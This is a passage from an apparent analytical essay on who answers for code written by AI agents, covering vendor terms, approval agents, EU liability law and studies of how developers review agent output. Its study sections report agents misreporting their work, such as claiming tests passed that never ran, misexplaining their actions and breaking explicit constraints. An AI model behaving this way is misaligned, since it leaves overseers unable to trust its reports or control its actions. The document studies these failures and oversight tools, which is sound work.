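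Cursor's place in the top row is also debatable. Its agent's refusal stops a merge only if the repository requires approvals, and Farrag and Saber infer that GitHub leaves that requirement off by default. According to Cursor's manual for this product, *PR Routing & Approval*, a finished run reports a successful status check by default, even if the agent declined to approve the change. A team that kept both defaults could merge a pull request that the agent had refused to approve, and the pull request would still show a passed check. The manual describes a setting that makes the check fail instead.

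### Four positions on merging

The tools differ most at the merge:

| Tool | Position on merging in the manual | Duty to check output in the vendor's terms |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | A person must merge the cloud agent's own pull requests | Explicit for individuals; none found in three business documents |
| Claude Code | Auto mode blocks merging a change no person has approved, until a person retries; otherwise the manual only advises review | Explicit in both consumer and commercial terms |
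| Cursor | An agent may approve changes up to a chosen risk level | Explicit |
| Devin | The manual recommends human review, but the interface offers merging and automatic merging | None found in the website terms |

The entry for Devin's terms is weak evidence because Farrag and Saber read the terms for Cognition's website. Cognition's separate *Platform Terms of Service* (2025), for people who sign up for Devin directly, are more relevant.

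Claude Code's block is on by default for people using the terminal or VS Code on Pro, Max and Team plans, but off by default for Enterprise accounts and for unattended runs, where a person is least likely to notice a bad merge. Users can also set limits for the agent in conversation, but the manual warns that these can disappear when the tool condenses a long session. At Bashi AI, too, written instructions could fail to reach a later session.

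The first version of the study reported that Claude Code's manual described no such block. That version made eight claims that a manual did not document something, and later readers refuted five. A third coder refuted four of these after reading each vendor's full set of pages and finding Claude Code's controls on approval, merging and deployment, and a prompt that Devin shows before it deploys a program to its own hosting. A later audit refuted the fifth. A company's lawyer or engineer, with less time to read, could easily miss the same pages.

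The researchers classified what they did find more consistently. A second coder, who had not seen the original labels, agreed on 23 of 25 decisions. Cohen's kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, was 0.81 for whether a check was compulsory and 0.75 for who performed it. These scores are uncertain because there were so few decisions, and the 95 per cent interval for the second runs from 0.28 to 1. Both disagreements concerned GitHub's rule that Copilot can't approve or merge its own pull request. The second coder couldn't find the quoted rule in the archive because the researchers had saved a broken link. They later found the correct page and confirmed the rule.

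### Cursor's terms and its approval agent

Clause 1.4 of Cursor's terms makes users "responsible for evaluating, and bearing all risks associated with" the suggestions they use. *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts* (Schneider, 2025) reports that Cursor added the user's duty to bear the risks on 19 June 2025, along with a warning about the limits of AI suggestions. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks contract terms, found the same clause in the version dated 3 September 2026, which is later than Farrag and Saber's study. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Cursor became Grok Build on 30 November, but the published terms still have this wording.

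Cursor also sells an agent that can do much of this evaluation. It scores a pull request's risk and reads any approval policies the team has stored with the code. It can wait about eight minutes for Cursor's other reviewing agents to finish, and won't approve the change if they report a problem that needs a person. If the change meets the team's criteria and falls below the risk limit, the agent can submit an approval. A pull request can't loosen the approval policy that applies to it.

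The approval agent decides without another reviewing agent's findings if that agent skipped the latest commit or hasn't started reviewing it. If a team doesn't write its own criteria, the approval agent uses criteria managed by Cursor. In that case, Cursor supplies both the criteria and the agent that applies them, while its terms leave the evaluation to the user.

A template in Cursor's *Assign PR reviewers*, for example, tells such an agent to approve very low-risk changes, approve low-risk ones unless something is unclear, and assign reviewers to anything riskier. It also tells the agent to rate security-sensitive changes high enough to need review. That rule might have caught the clinic's mistake, but only if the agent had recognised a one-line change to a logout time as security-sensitive.

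There is a good argument that Cursor's terms and its product don't conflict. Someone who delegates a check is usually still responsible for it, just as taxpayers are responsible for the figures in a return that software filled in. On this view, clause 1.4 makes the customer responsible for the evaluation, whoever or whatever carries it out. Cursor's manual also warns that the product "does not replace a full code review", so customers can't easily claim that Cursor told them to stop reading the code.

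Farrag and Saber accept that responsibility may stay with the user, but they argue that the record can't show whether the user met it, because the platform stores an approval in the same form whether a person or the agent made the judgement. GitHub's audit log has a field that marks an actor as an AI agent. But a Cursor automation runs under the login of the user who set it up, or under a shared service account once a team takes ownership of it. Farrag and Saber found no page stating that GitHub would mark either account as an agent.

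This reply shows that the record is inadequate, but not that the contract is incoherent. A person's approval is at least weak evidence that the customer evaluated the output, while the agent's approval shows at most that the customer once chose some settings. If choosing sensible settings is enough to meet the duty, the company needs to record those settings, who chose them and why. Cursor lets every member of a Team plan create and edit these approval agents, so the person who chose the settings behind an approval may not be the person managers expect to answer for the change.

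The claim that no record shows whether the user met the duty is a claim that something is missing from the manuals, like the eight claims that Farrag and Saber retested. They point this out themselves and suggest keeping in mind that three of those eight held up. This claim has better support than the eight had at first, because two people read the vendors' pages in full, but a record could exist that no manual describes.

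Farrag and Saber also concede that much of their argument depends on one page of Cursor's manual. However, GitHub, Greptile and cubic now offer agent approval too. Greptile's *Auto-approve PRs* describes an agent that approves low-risk changes that it has given a perfect review score. cubic's *Auto-approval* advertises the option to "skip human review" for changes that its agent classifies as safe. This option is off by default, and teams can first run it in a trial mode that submits no real approvals.

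Customers with a Master Services Agreement have slightly different duties from users on the ordinary terms. They are responsible for evaluating the risks of using suggestions, but that clause doesn't require them to bear all of those risks. Both groups bear all the risks of a feature that runs code without confirmation. Cursor also warrants to customers with the agreement that its service will work substantially as the manuals describe.

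This warranty ties the contract to the manual, although Farrag and Saber say that neither document refers to the other. If the agent approved a change above the customer's risk limit, the customer could argue that Cursor had broken its promise. That argument would be much harder to make if the agent had wrongly scored a bad change as low-risk and then approved it, because Cursor doesn't promise in the manual that the scores are right.

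### GitHub's agent and the word "output"

GitHub's manual describes an agent that writes commits and opens pull requests, but its terms for individual users describe a service that takes "Input" and returns "Output". The terms make users responsible for "reviewing, testing, and validating any Output before use", and their section on AI never uses the word "agent". According to Farrag and Saber, the closest provision in the terms covers machine accounts, whose owners are ultimately responsible for what the machine does.

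Validating output "before use" works reasonably well for a pull request, since a person can check the code before merging it. It doesn't work for an agent that runs commands, because each command takes effect as the agent produces it. GitHub's manual for its command-line agent calls the permission prompt a key safety mechanism, then describes an autopilot mode in which the user grants full permissions and the agent finishes without asking. A user in that mode can't check each command before it runs.

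Other vendors have started to adapt their wording. Treude notes that Anthropic's consumer terms define "Actions" to include "software manipulation". Cursor's clause on running code automatically makes the user solely responsible for the results, including for having safeguards and monitoring in place. Terms that name what an agent does therefore clarify the user's position without necessarily improving it.

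GitHub's business terms are harder to interpret. Treude read Copilot terms from October 2024, which GitHub's *Customer Terms* now apply only to licences bought directly before 5 March 2026. Newer direct customers come under the Generative AI Services Terms. Farrag and Saber searched that document for 21 expressions of a duty to check output, such as "validate", and found none. GitHub's terms for individuals contain nine. The business document uses "agent" only for agents that customers build or install from templates. Its "Shared Responsibility" section makes customers solely responsible for the agents they build.

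One explanation is that consumer contracts have to state duties that business customers are expected to know. Farrag and Saber doubt that this is the full explanation. Anthropic's consumer and commercial contracts each contain six of the 21 terms, and Sourcegraph explicitly tells business customers in its short AI terms to review and validate output.

Farrag and Saber searched GitHub's own AI terms for businesses and found no instruction to review what Copilot writes. Business customers may still have a duty to check it. Other law may impose one, and Farrag and Saber did not read the Microsoft terms that apply to companies buying GitHub through Microsoft.

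### From the company to the developer

Even an explicit duty to check the output usually falls on the company that signed the contract. That leaves open who must do the checking: the developer who assigned the task, the one who approved the change or an administrator who chose the settings. Cursor's Master Services Agreement requires customers to tell their users about the provisions that apply to them. Treude found that vendors rarely explain these obligations in the product itself, so a developer may learn of them only from an employer. If the employer doesn't explain them and then blames the approver for failing to evaluate the output, it would be holding that person to a duty it had agreed to explain.

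## European Union law: duties a contract cannot remove

A vendor's contract can settle how the vendor and its customer share a loss, but it can't take away the rights of someone who never signed it. In the European Union, three laws matter most for software that agents write. The revised Product Liability Directive requires manufacturers to compensate people harmed by defective products. The Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of digital products to deal with security weaknesses. The AI Act regulates AI systems, including how people oversee some of them. None of these laws contains special rules for coding agents. This is the timetable as of early December 2026:

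| Law | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents | 11 September 2026 |
| Product Liability Directive | Compensation for harm from products new to the market | 9 December 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Most other duties | 11 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Human oversight of listed high-risk uses, such as credit assessment | 2 December 2027 |
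| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Human oversight of high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

### Liability without fault

Under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), an injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. They don't have to show that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

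This makes human review much less important than it was at Bashi AI or the clinic. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) lists the defences a manufacturer can use, and careful review isn't one of them. The closest defence is that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge at the time. According to the directive's recitals, its opening explanatory paragraphs, the test is the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what the manufacturer actually knew.

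Software counts as a product whether it runs on a device or over the internet. The manufacturer is whoever develops a product, has someone else design or make it, or sells it under their own name, so a company whose agents write its product is still the manufacturer. The recitals also treat providers of AI systems as manufacturers, but they class "the mere source code of software" as information, so agent-written code probably matters only once it runs as part of a product.

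Under the directive, only people can claim, not companies, and only for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological damage), damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, or the loss or corruption of data that isn't used for work at all. The car rental companies in the PocketOS case would therefore have had no claim under the directive, even if EU law had applied. Nor would the clinic's patients, because the recitals exclude privacy infringements. The patients might have a claim under data protection law, and the rental companies under a contract or national negligence law. The European Commission proposed easier rules of evidence for negligence claims involving AI but withdrew the proposal in 2025, according to the European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026).

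The new rules cover products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The original text read "after 9 December", which would have left products launched on that day under neither the old directive nor the new one. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date in May. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, although the recitals suggest that an update that substantially modifies a product can bring it under the new rules.

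The directive takes effect through national laws, which member states must have in force by 9 December 2026. By June, about a third of them had published draft bills, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), and Faegre Drinker (2026) reported that many were not progressing. Some countries will probably miss the deadline. There, an injured person normally can't sue a company under the directive alone, though courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as possible.

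### Security flaws and open-source work

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers hardware and software that connect to a device or network. It excludes websites that don't support the functions of such a product, so it probably wouldn't cover the clinic's booking site. The manufacturer is responsible for meeting the Act's requirements, whoever or whatever wrote the code. From December 2027, manufacturers must assess and document a product's security risks, design it to meet security requirements, and handle vulnerabilities for as long as they have to support it.

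The reporting duties already apply. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product, or that a severe incident has affected the product's security, and a full notification within 72 hours. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, it must also send a final report no later than 14 days after a fix becomes available for an exploited vulnerability, or within a month for a severe incident. A flaw that an agent introduces and nobody exploits doesn't trigger these duties.

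Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains that the obligations cover products of any age, including unsupported ones, but don't require manufacturers to search old products for problems. They depend on when the manufacturer becomes aware of a problem, which could be hard to establish if an agent records an attack in a log that nobody reads. A company that has agents monitor its software would therefore be wise to have them alert a person immediately.

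Both laws treat open-source work more leniently. The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't apply to people who contribute code to open-source products that are not their responsibility, or to projects that nobody runs commercially. Foundations and similar bodies that support projects meant for commercial use have lighter duties than manufacturers. The Product Liability Directive also exempts non-commercial open-source software, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for its defects, even if they came from an agent's pull request that a volunteer maintainer accepted. This seems fair, since the company earns money from the product and can test it before selling it.

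### Who must oversee a high-risk system

Article 14 of the AI Act applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output.

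Under Article 26(2), the organisation using the system, called the deployer, must appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them in the work. An approver without the power to block a change would not meet this standard. The provision on automation bias is weaker, because it requires only awareness. A developer may know that they trust an agent too much and still approve a long diff at the end of a working day.

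Farrag and Saber point out that nothing in the Act's classification makes coding agents high-risk. National Law Review reports that the high-risk class covers certain uses, including employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, as well as AI in some regulated products. Writing code for a high-risk system doesn't put an agent in that class. For example, if Bashi AI's software assessed individual borrowers in the EU, the software might be high-risk, but writing it would not make the agents high-risk. A coding agent might be high-risk if a company also used it to evaluate its developers' performance.

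The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, further narrowed the class of high-risk systems. AI can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, but the amendment excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of tasks such as automation or quality control. Systems whose failure would endanger health and safety still count. The amendment also delayed Articles 14 and 26, which had been due to apply to the listed uses from August 2026.

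Article 4 of the AI Act does affect ordinary users of coding agents. It requires all providers and deployers of AI systems to support the AI literacy of staff who work with those systems. Since the amendment, providers and deployers don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

### A fire caused by an update

In a hypothetical example, a company sells a smart heater in February 2027, in a member state that has adopted the new liability rules. The next month, a developer asks a coding agent to make the heater's built-in software use less electricity. The agent removes a check of the temperature sensor that looks redundant but also switches off the heat if the sensor stops responding. The tests pass, a second developer approves the pull request, and the company sends the update to its customers. A year later, a sensor fails in one home, and the heater stays on and starts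 a fire.

The owner could claim for some of the losses but not others:

| Loss | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Burns to the owner's hands | Yes | Personal injury |
| A sofa | Yes | Private property |
| A laptop used for work and at home | Yes | Not used exclusively for work |
| Family photographs on the laptop | Yes, unless a free backup exists | Private data |
| Client files on the laptop | No | Data used for work |
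| The heater | No | The defective product itself |

The owner would sue the heater company as the manufacturer. In this claim, the developer who approved the update doesn't become a moral crumple zone, but the directive doesn't stop the company from blaming them internally.

The company can't avoid liability by showing that the heater was safe when it left the factory, because the defect came from a software update that the company controlled. Showing that the agent's mistake was unpredictable wouldn't help either, because what matters is whether anyone could have discovered the defect in the heater. A test with the sensor unplugged would have revealed it.

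If the heater clearly started the fire during ordinary use, a court would probably treat this as an obvious malfunction and presume a defect. Once the owner has established a defect, the court must also presume that it caused the damage if such defects typically cause that kind of damage. The owner doesn't have to work out which agent went wrong, or at which step. The European Law Institute explains that a claimant can show that software is defective from how it behaves, without examining the code.

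The case is harder if the company blames the wall socket and the heater is too badly burned to examine. Once the owner has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds, which could include the pull request, the test results and the agents' session logs. A log in which a reviewing agent warned that the heater might no longer switch off would be strong evidence for the owner. The court must keep disclosure proportionate and can protect trade secrets. It can also require the company to present complicated material in an understandable form.

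If the company fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the heater was defective. If the company discloses it but technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the owner only has to show that a defect, or its link to the fire, is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions, but may need its own logs to do so.

Those logs may no longer exist. The owner has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable, and a claim can generally arise up to ten years after the product reached the market. At Bashi, the agents' transcripts disappeared after about 30 days. The directive requires a defendant to disclose evidence "at the defendant's disposal", but doesn't settle what happens if routine deletion has already removed it. The recitals extend the presumption of a defect to products that lack legally required logging functions,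 but those functions record how the heater operated, not how agents wrote its software.

### Recovering the money from the tool vendor

After compensating the owner, the heater company may try to recover the money from the vendor of the coding agent. The directive gives it a right to pursue other businesses that are liable under the directive for the same damage, and national law governs how it can do so. No court has yet decided whether the vendor of a coding agent would be liable. Wolf Theiss expects court decisions on the new rules to take some time because the rules cover only new products (*EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026*, 2026).

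The vendor is liable as the maker of a defective component only if it supplied a component of the heater. That is doubtful, because the agent never became part of the heater, and the company itself used the agent to produce the code. A better argument is that the agent is itself a defective product. The European Law Institute briefly raises a similar possibility, in which someone asks an AI to write a device's built-in software and the software then damages the device.

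A court would first have to decide whether the vendor supplied a product or performed a service. Software that customers use over the internet is a product, but a service that a provider carries out with software generally is not. The Institute tentatively suggests asking who chose the software, who decided when to run it, who gave it instructions and who checked its output. In the example, the heater company did all four, so the agent looks like a product. An agent that finds its own tasks and has the vendor's other agents check the results would look more like a service. If courts adopt this test, contract terms that make customers check the output may count against vendors, because checking by the customer is a sign that the vendor supplied a product.

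A mistake wouldn't necessarily make the agent defective. The Institute notes that software errors are largely unavoidable and that the law doesn't require absolute safety. Judges would have to decide how safe a coding agent should be when its vendor expects customers to review the code but can foresee that many won't. They would also have to decide whether the agent's defect legally caused the fire, given that a developer approved the change. Causation is mostly a matter of national law, so the answer may differ between countries.

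The heater's owner could sue the vendor directly on the same theory, and the vendor's liability cap can't limit that claim. But the directive's ban on such limits protects only the injured person, so the vendor may still be able to rely on its contract against the heater company. The directive expressly allows a small software maker to agree with a manufacturer that the manufacturer won't seek recourse for a defective software component. It doesn't settle whether a large vendor's liability cap could similarly limit recourse. For now, a company that sells agent-written software should expect to compensate injured customers, and it may recover little from the vendor.

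The session logs could matter even more in this dispute than in the owner's claim, because the two companies would be arguing over what the agent did and what its instructions were. The heater company would have a weak case if it had told the agent to remove sensor checks, and a much stronger one if the agent had disabled a safety function despite explicit instructions to keep it.

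## Seventeen developers: what overseeing an agent consists of

Careful review might have kept the faulty update out of people's homes, though it would not have protected the heater company from the owner's claim. Three Microsoft researchers interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 to find out what they do when they oversee an agent. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), published in June, reports the results.

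All 17 developers used agents for work at least once a week, and 13 had been programming for seven years or more. Twelve came from separate teams at Microsoft because developers at other companies hesitated to discuss confidential work. Fifteen used GitHub Copilot, a Microsoft product, so some may have been reluctant to criticise it to colleagues. Most worked at companies with generous AI budgets, and cost played little part in their decisions. The interviews are good evidence of what experienced, well-equipped developers said they did in 2025, but they can't show how common each habit was.

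### Before, during and after a run

The researchers asked what developers did before, during and after an agent's run, and sorted the answers into four kinds of work: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it run, and reviewing the result.

One engineering manager set limits by keeping a list of things the agent must never delete. Another developer constantly updated a file that explained the repository to the agent. Others used the default settings, and one used an agent that a different team had set up. Several felt they had little control over what agents did, and later evidence supports them. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, examined 20,574 real sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected an agent or objected to its work. In 38 per cent of these, the agent had broken an explicit constraint. This shows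 that stating a limit isn't enough to enforce it, but not how often agents obey, because developers rarely comment when an agent does.

Planning meant agreeing on an approach before the agent wrote any code, often by splitting the task into small pieces that could be tested separately. One developer wrote the central few lines himself when the agent kept misunderstanding what he wanted. The hard part was knowing how much to spell out. Another developer gave the example of a trip from X to Y with a stop at T. An agent may write code for only those three places, when the program needs a setting for how long to stop. The clinic's request had the same weakness, since the support worker presumably thought it was obvious who "people" were.

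Few developers watched agents at work, but in the interviews they described all kinds of review. One developer read and approved every line of production code because colleagues relied on him to know exactly how it worked. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a demo.

Reviewing was difficult partly because the developers hadn't written the code. One spent a long time working out how the program was put together just to change a font size. There was also a lot of code to read, and each correction added more, because an agent asked to fix one thing might change others. GitHub can cancel an approval when the code changes, as it did at Bashi, but somebody still has to read the new version.

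The volume of code has remained a problem. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) draws on 24 interviews and a survey of 2,590 people at a large software company. Reviewers there were focusing more on design and intent, and AI-assisted coding had added to their work. Those who used AI for review had no less difficulty keeping up. AI review may still help, since the people with the most to read may be the most likely to try it.

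### Why few developers watched

Most of the 17 developers never deliberately read an agent's reasoning as it worked, and the others only glanced at it. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that the tasks were too small to need watching. For production software, developers usually gave agents jobs that took a "few dozen seconds to a minute", and it was easier to wait for the result.

Watching also had limited benefits. An agent's stated reasons didn't always match what it had done. One developer estimated that agents misexplained their actions 10 per cent of the time, and sounded just as confident when they did. Another found that redirecting an agent mid-task didn't work, so he would stop it, rewrite the request and start again. Developers mostly relied on rough warning signs, such as an unusually long run.

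The longest runs the developers described took 15 to 25 minutes, but the tools have changed a great deal since then. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that carry out long tasks such as replicating research, with more activity than a user can follow. At Bashi, Manji kept many sessions going at once. Developers in 2025 had little need to watch a one-minute run, while someone supervising several long runs has more reason to watch but can't follow them all.

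Newer interviews suggest that people still avoid watching agents closely as they work. Several practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) skipped the agent's reasoning or gave up on reading it because there was too much. One said that following it closely would make them "more of a maintainer of AI" than someone who benefits from it. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), Yan, Lei and colleagues interviewed 12 experienced users. Most reviewed the work once it was finished, though some monitored ambiguous or risky tasks. Software now does some of the monitoring, as in Claude Code's auto mode.

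### Four shortcuts in review

Because they couldn't examine everything, developers looked for evidence that was quicker to check. Dhanorkar and colleagues identify four such shortcuts and defend them as a necessary response to the amount of work, not laziness. That seems fair, but interviews can't show how many mistakes the shortcuts let through.

One developer said he looked at the plan and the result and didn't care what the agent did in between. Relying on the plan is reasonable when the main risk is a bad approach, because a plan is short and a person can correct it before any code exists. But the plan is weaker evidence of what the agent did afterwards. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared agents' plans with logs of their actions in 2,646 real sessions and found that agents abandoned an average of 27.7 per cent of the planned steps.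 The comparison is approximate because it sorted actions into only six types, such as reading and writing. Departing from the plan wasn't necessarily a mistake, since developers were no more likely to alter the code later when an agent had departed further.

Suppose the clinic's agent plans to delete old insurance scans after checking that no open claim needs them. The claims system is offline that day, so the agent skips the check and deletes the scans anyway. A developer who reads only the plan will approve the work believing that the agent made the check.

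**Treating passing tests as proof.** One developer argued that nobody would have to look at the code if people took full responsibility for the tests and the specification captured everything the product needed. Those conditions are hard to meet. Tests are strong evidence when someone has written them from the original requirements and included the awkward cases, but much weaker when they happen to miss the mistake. For example, the clinic might want to offer each cancelled appointment to the patient who has waited longest. If the test patients joined the waiting list in alphabetical order by surname, a program that wrongly sorts them by surname will pass.

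Sun and colleagues deliberately made 500 changes of this kind to existing programs. Each broke a documented behaviour while the program's own tests still passed. This shows that ordinary test suites can miss such errors, but not how often agents make them.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice faults in an agent's code. They gave 36 participants short programming tasks with a coding agent, which sometimes produced faulty code that passed the supplied checks. They told participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the fault in 28 of 71 such tasks. In 79 per cent of the tasks where they missed or failed to fix it, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

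In 65 of the 71 tasks, the developers did something beyond running the supplied checks, but they produced a result that could reveal the fault in only 35, and in five of those they didn't realise what it meant. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when it added up a customer's bill. Rerunning the example provided wouldn't show this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. The success rate ranged from 8 to 75 per cent depending on the task, so the overall rate is a poor guide to how many faults reviewers miss at work, and the mismatch between the developers' confidence and their results is more informative.

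Developers skimmed for signs of trouble by glancing at summaries, lists of changed files and the names of new functions. One had the agent draw a diagram of how data moved through a large pull request. Skimming works for problems visible on the surface, such as an unnecessary function, and may be enough for a prototype. It is bad at catching a single exception among many similar changes. For example, if an agent renames "client" to "patient" in 60 files, a reviewer may check ten and approve the rest. If an insurer's system expects the name "client" in one of the unchecked files, claims will stop going through.

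Skimming the agent's own summary is also risky because the summary can be incomplete or wrong. In the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, the final report mentioned about one action in eleven. A short report has to leave things out, but some also contained claims that the log didn't support. One was that all tests had passed, when the agent had searched the test files but never run them. The further the agent had departed from the plan, the more closely its report resembled the plan, so a developer who compares the two may find that they agree even though neither matches the work.

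Tang and colleagues found inaccurate reports of this sort in 23 per cent of the episodes where developers objected. These episodes became less common up to April 2026, but a growing share of them involved inaccurate reports. As agents improve, reviewers may therefore have fewer mistakes to find but be less able to rely on the agents' reports to find them.

Some developers trusted the agent with technology they didn't know well. One relied on it when using a software library she had never worked with. Another released a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that they "looked legit". People rely on specialists in a similar way, and it is sensible if a mistake would be easy to reverse or someone who knows the subject will also check the work. But unfamiliar code is where these developers most needed to catch mistakes and were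 least able to. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, beginners fixed 17 per cent of the hidden faults and advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent, although the groups had only six and seven people. The less experienced participants weren't correspondingly less confident.

One developer gave the same request to two agents and felt safer when they agreed. This check helps if the agents are likely to make different mistakes. But two agents asked how to submit an insurance claim might both follow a public guide that the insurer has since replaced. They would then agree on an outdated procedure, and a developer who has never dealt with insurers might not notice the error.

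### A proposal to explain the process

Developers use all four shortcuts because the diff leaves out the agent's reasons and the log is too long to read. *Beyond the 'Diff'* (2026) proposes a system that shows more than a diff but takes less reading than a full log. The system is meant to address "agentic entropy", the gradual drift of a program away from its intended design as agents make changes that each seem to work. People write down the program's design rules in a form that software can check. The system then records the agent's stated reasoning along with its actions, and turns the record into a diagram that marks any step that conflicts with a rule.

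In the paper's example, a website's rules require every database query to go through one module. A user asks an agent to make the product catalogue faster, and the agent puts a query in another part of the program. The site speeds up and the tests pass. A reviewer might see nothing wrong in the diff, but the system would flag the agent's stated intention to bypass the module.

Once someone had written the rule, an ordinary automated check could probably find this violation from the code alone. A record of the agent's reasoning would be more useful where there is no rule, as at the clinic, but then the system would have nothing to compare the record with. The approach also depends on agents stating their real reasons, and the interviewed developers had learned to doubt that they do.

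The paper's most interesting requirement is that reviewers should be able to reconstruct the agent's main steps independently. If they can't, the company should take it as a sign that its reviewers are losing their understanding of the system. Checking for this would measure oversight much better than checking whether someone had opened a log, but it would take time that reviewers may not have. The paper includes no test with users.

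### Recording more and understanding more

Experiments on other displays suggest that a better record doesn't necessarily produce better judgement. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to judge answers from an agent that searches the web. Participants identified 39 per cent of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65 per cent with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. However, they took longer with the list, and the questions were different for each display. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

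The researchers then built the list into a fuller display and tested it against the agent's ordinary log with 12 new participants. Yan and colleagues ran a similar comparison with 20 people, using a diagram of a coding agent's recorded actions.

| Experiment | What people had to do | Correct with ordinary log | Correct with new display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | Decide whether the agent's answer was right | 73% | 77% |
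| Yan and colleagues | Answer questions about what happened in a run and what went wrong | 76% | 95% |

Both experiments were small, and only the second involved code. Still, the difference makes sense, because a clear diagram can show what an agent did, but a person judging the result also has to know what the agent should have done. Yan and colleagues' diagram marks failed actions in red, and at the clinic no action failed. A diagram of that run would show a changed setting, a passed test and, among the other steps, the reviewing agent's objection. A one-line note that the agent had assumed "people" included staff would have been more useful.

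Even a list of assumptions can mislead. Among people who accepted wrong answers, those using Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' fuller display rated their confidence at 4.8 on a seven-point scale, against 3.6 for those using the ordinary log. The display gave a requirement a green tick whenever the agent reported meeting it, even if the report was false. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), a study of 34 participants, suggests that fuller explanations may instead lead developers to question an AI reviewer more often, which would help only if they questioned the wrong advice rather than the sound advice.

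A full record is still worth keeping, because investigators may need it after a failure and software can search it before anything goes wrong. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest marking any claimed result that has no matching check in the log. A reviewer would then see a warning beside "all tests pass" if no tests had run, without reading the log. Sun and colleagues go further by having a second model pick out the decisions that a person should verify. They tested eight models on records of real sessions, cut off just before the user objected to something. Organising the evidence into a graph usually helped the models find the disputed decision, but the researchers didn't measure whether people then made better judgements.

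No one has yet run that experiment on real pull requests. *Information Needs in Code Review* (2026) plans to show reviewers the diff alone, the agent's full record, or evidence extracted from that record.

Companies could try telling reviewers how their past decisions turned out. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results halfway through, and the share of hidden faults they fixed rose from 28 to 51 per cent. Practice may explain some of the improvement. Participants got better at recognising a fault when a check exposed one, but they were no more likely to make extra checks.

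## Very large agent teams and the argument over reading code

Some companies now merge far more changes than their reviewers could read. Anthropic (2026) reports merging about 2,500 changes a day in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day as of September. The September figure is closer to a record than an average. Willison (2026), in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, describes the company's own chart, which shows about 17,000 merges a day in early September and a peak of 30,401 on the 9th.

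### How long the reading would take

Suppose a person needs ten minutes to read each change. Thirty thousand changes would take 300,000 minutes, or 5,000 hours, every day.

| Changes merged in a day | Reading time at ten minutes each | People reading for eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 (May average) | 417 hours | 52 |
| 17,000 (early September) | 2,833 hours | 354 |
| 30,000 (around the peak) | 5,000 hours | 625 |

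Ten minutes is an assumption. Many changes are probably trivial, while a change like Bashi's front-end redesign, with 1,325 changed lines, would take much longer. But even at one minute per change, the busiest day would occupy about 63 people who did nothing else.

Smaller companies run into the same limit. *Code review bottlenecks* (John Wang, 2026) reports that the median wait for a first review at the software company Assembled rose from 3.5 hours to over 16 after engineers adopted agents. Assembled then built an automated reviewer that approves low-risk pull requests, and merges reached 2.4 times their level before agents. Output of large pull requests rose 3.5-fold, although the automated reviewer generally left those to people. The most likely reason is that people had stopped spending time on small changes, but the figures don't show how carefully they read the large ones.

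### What people still check at Anthropic

In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, says Claude writes about 80 per cent of the merged code. An internal agent merges more than half of all code, while engineers direct the work, set its intent and "own" final approval.

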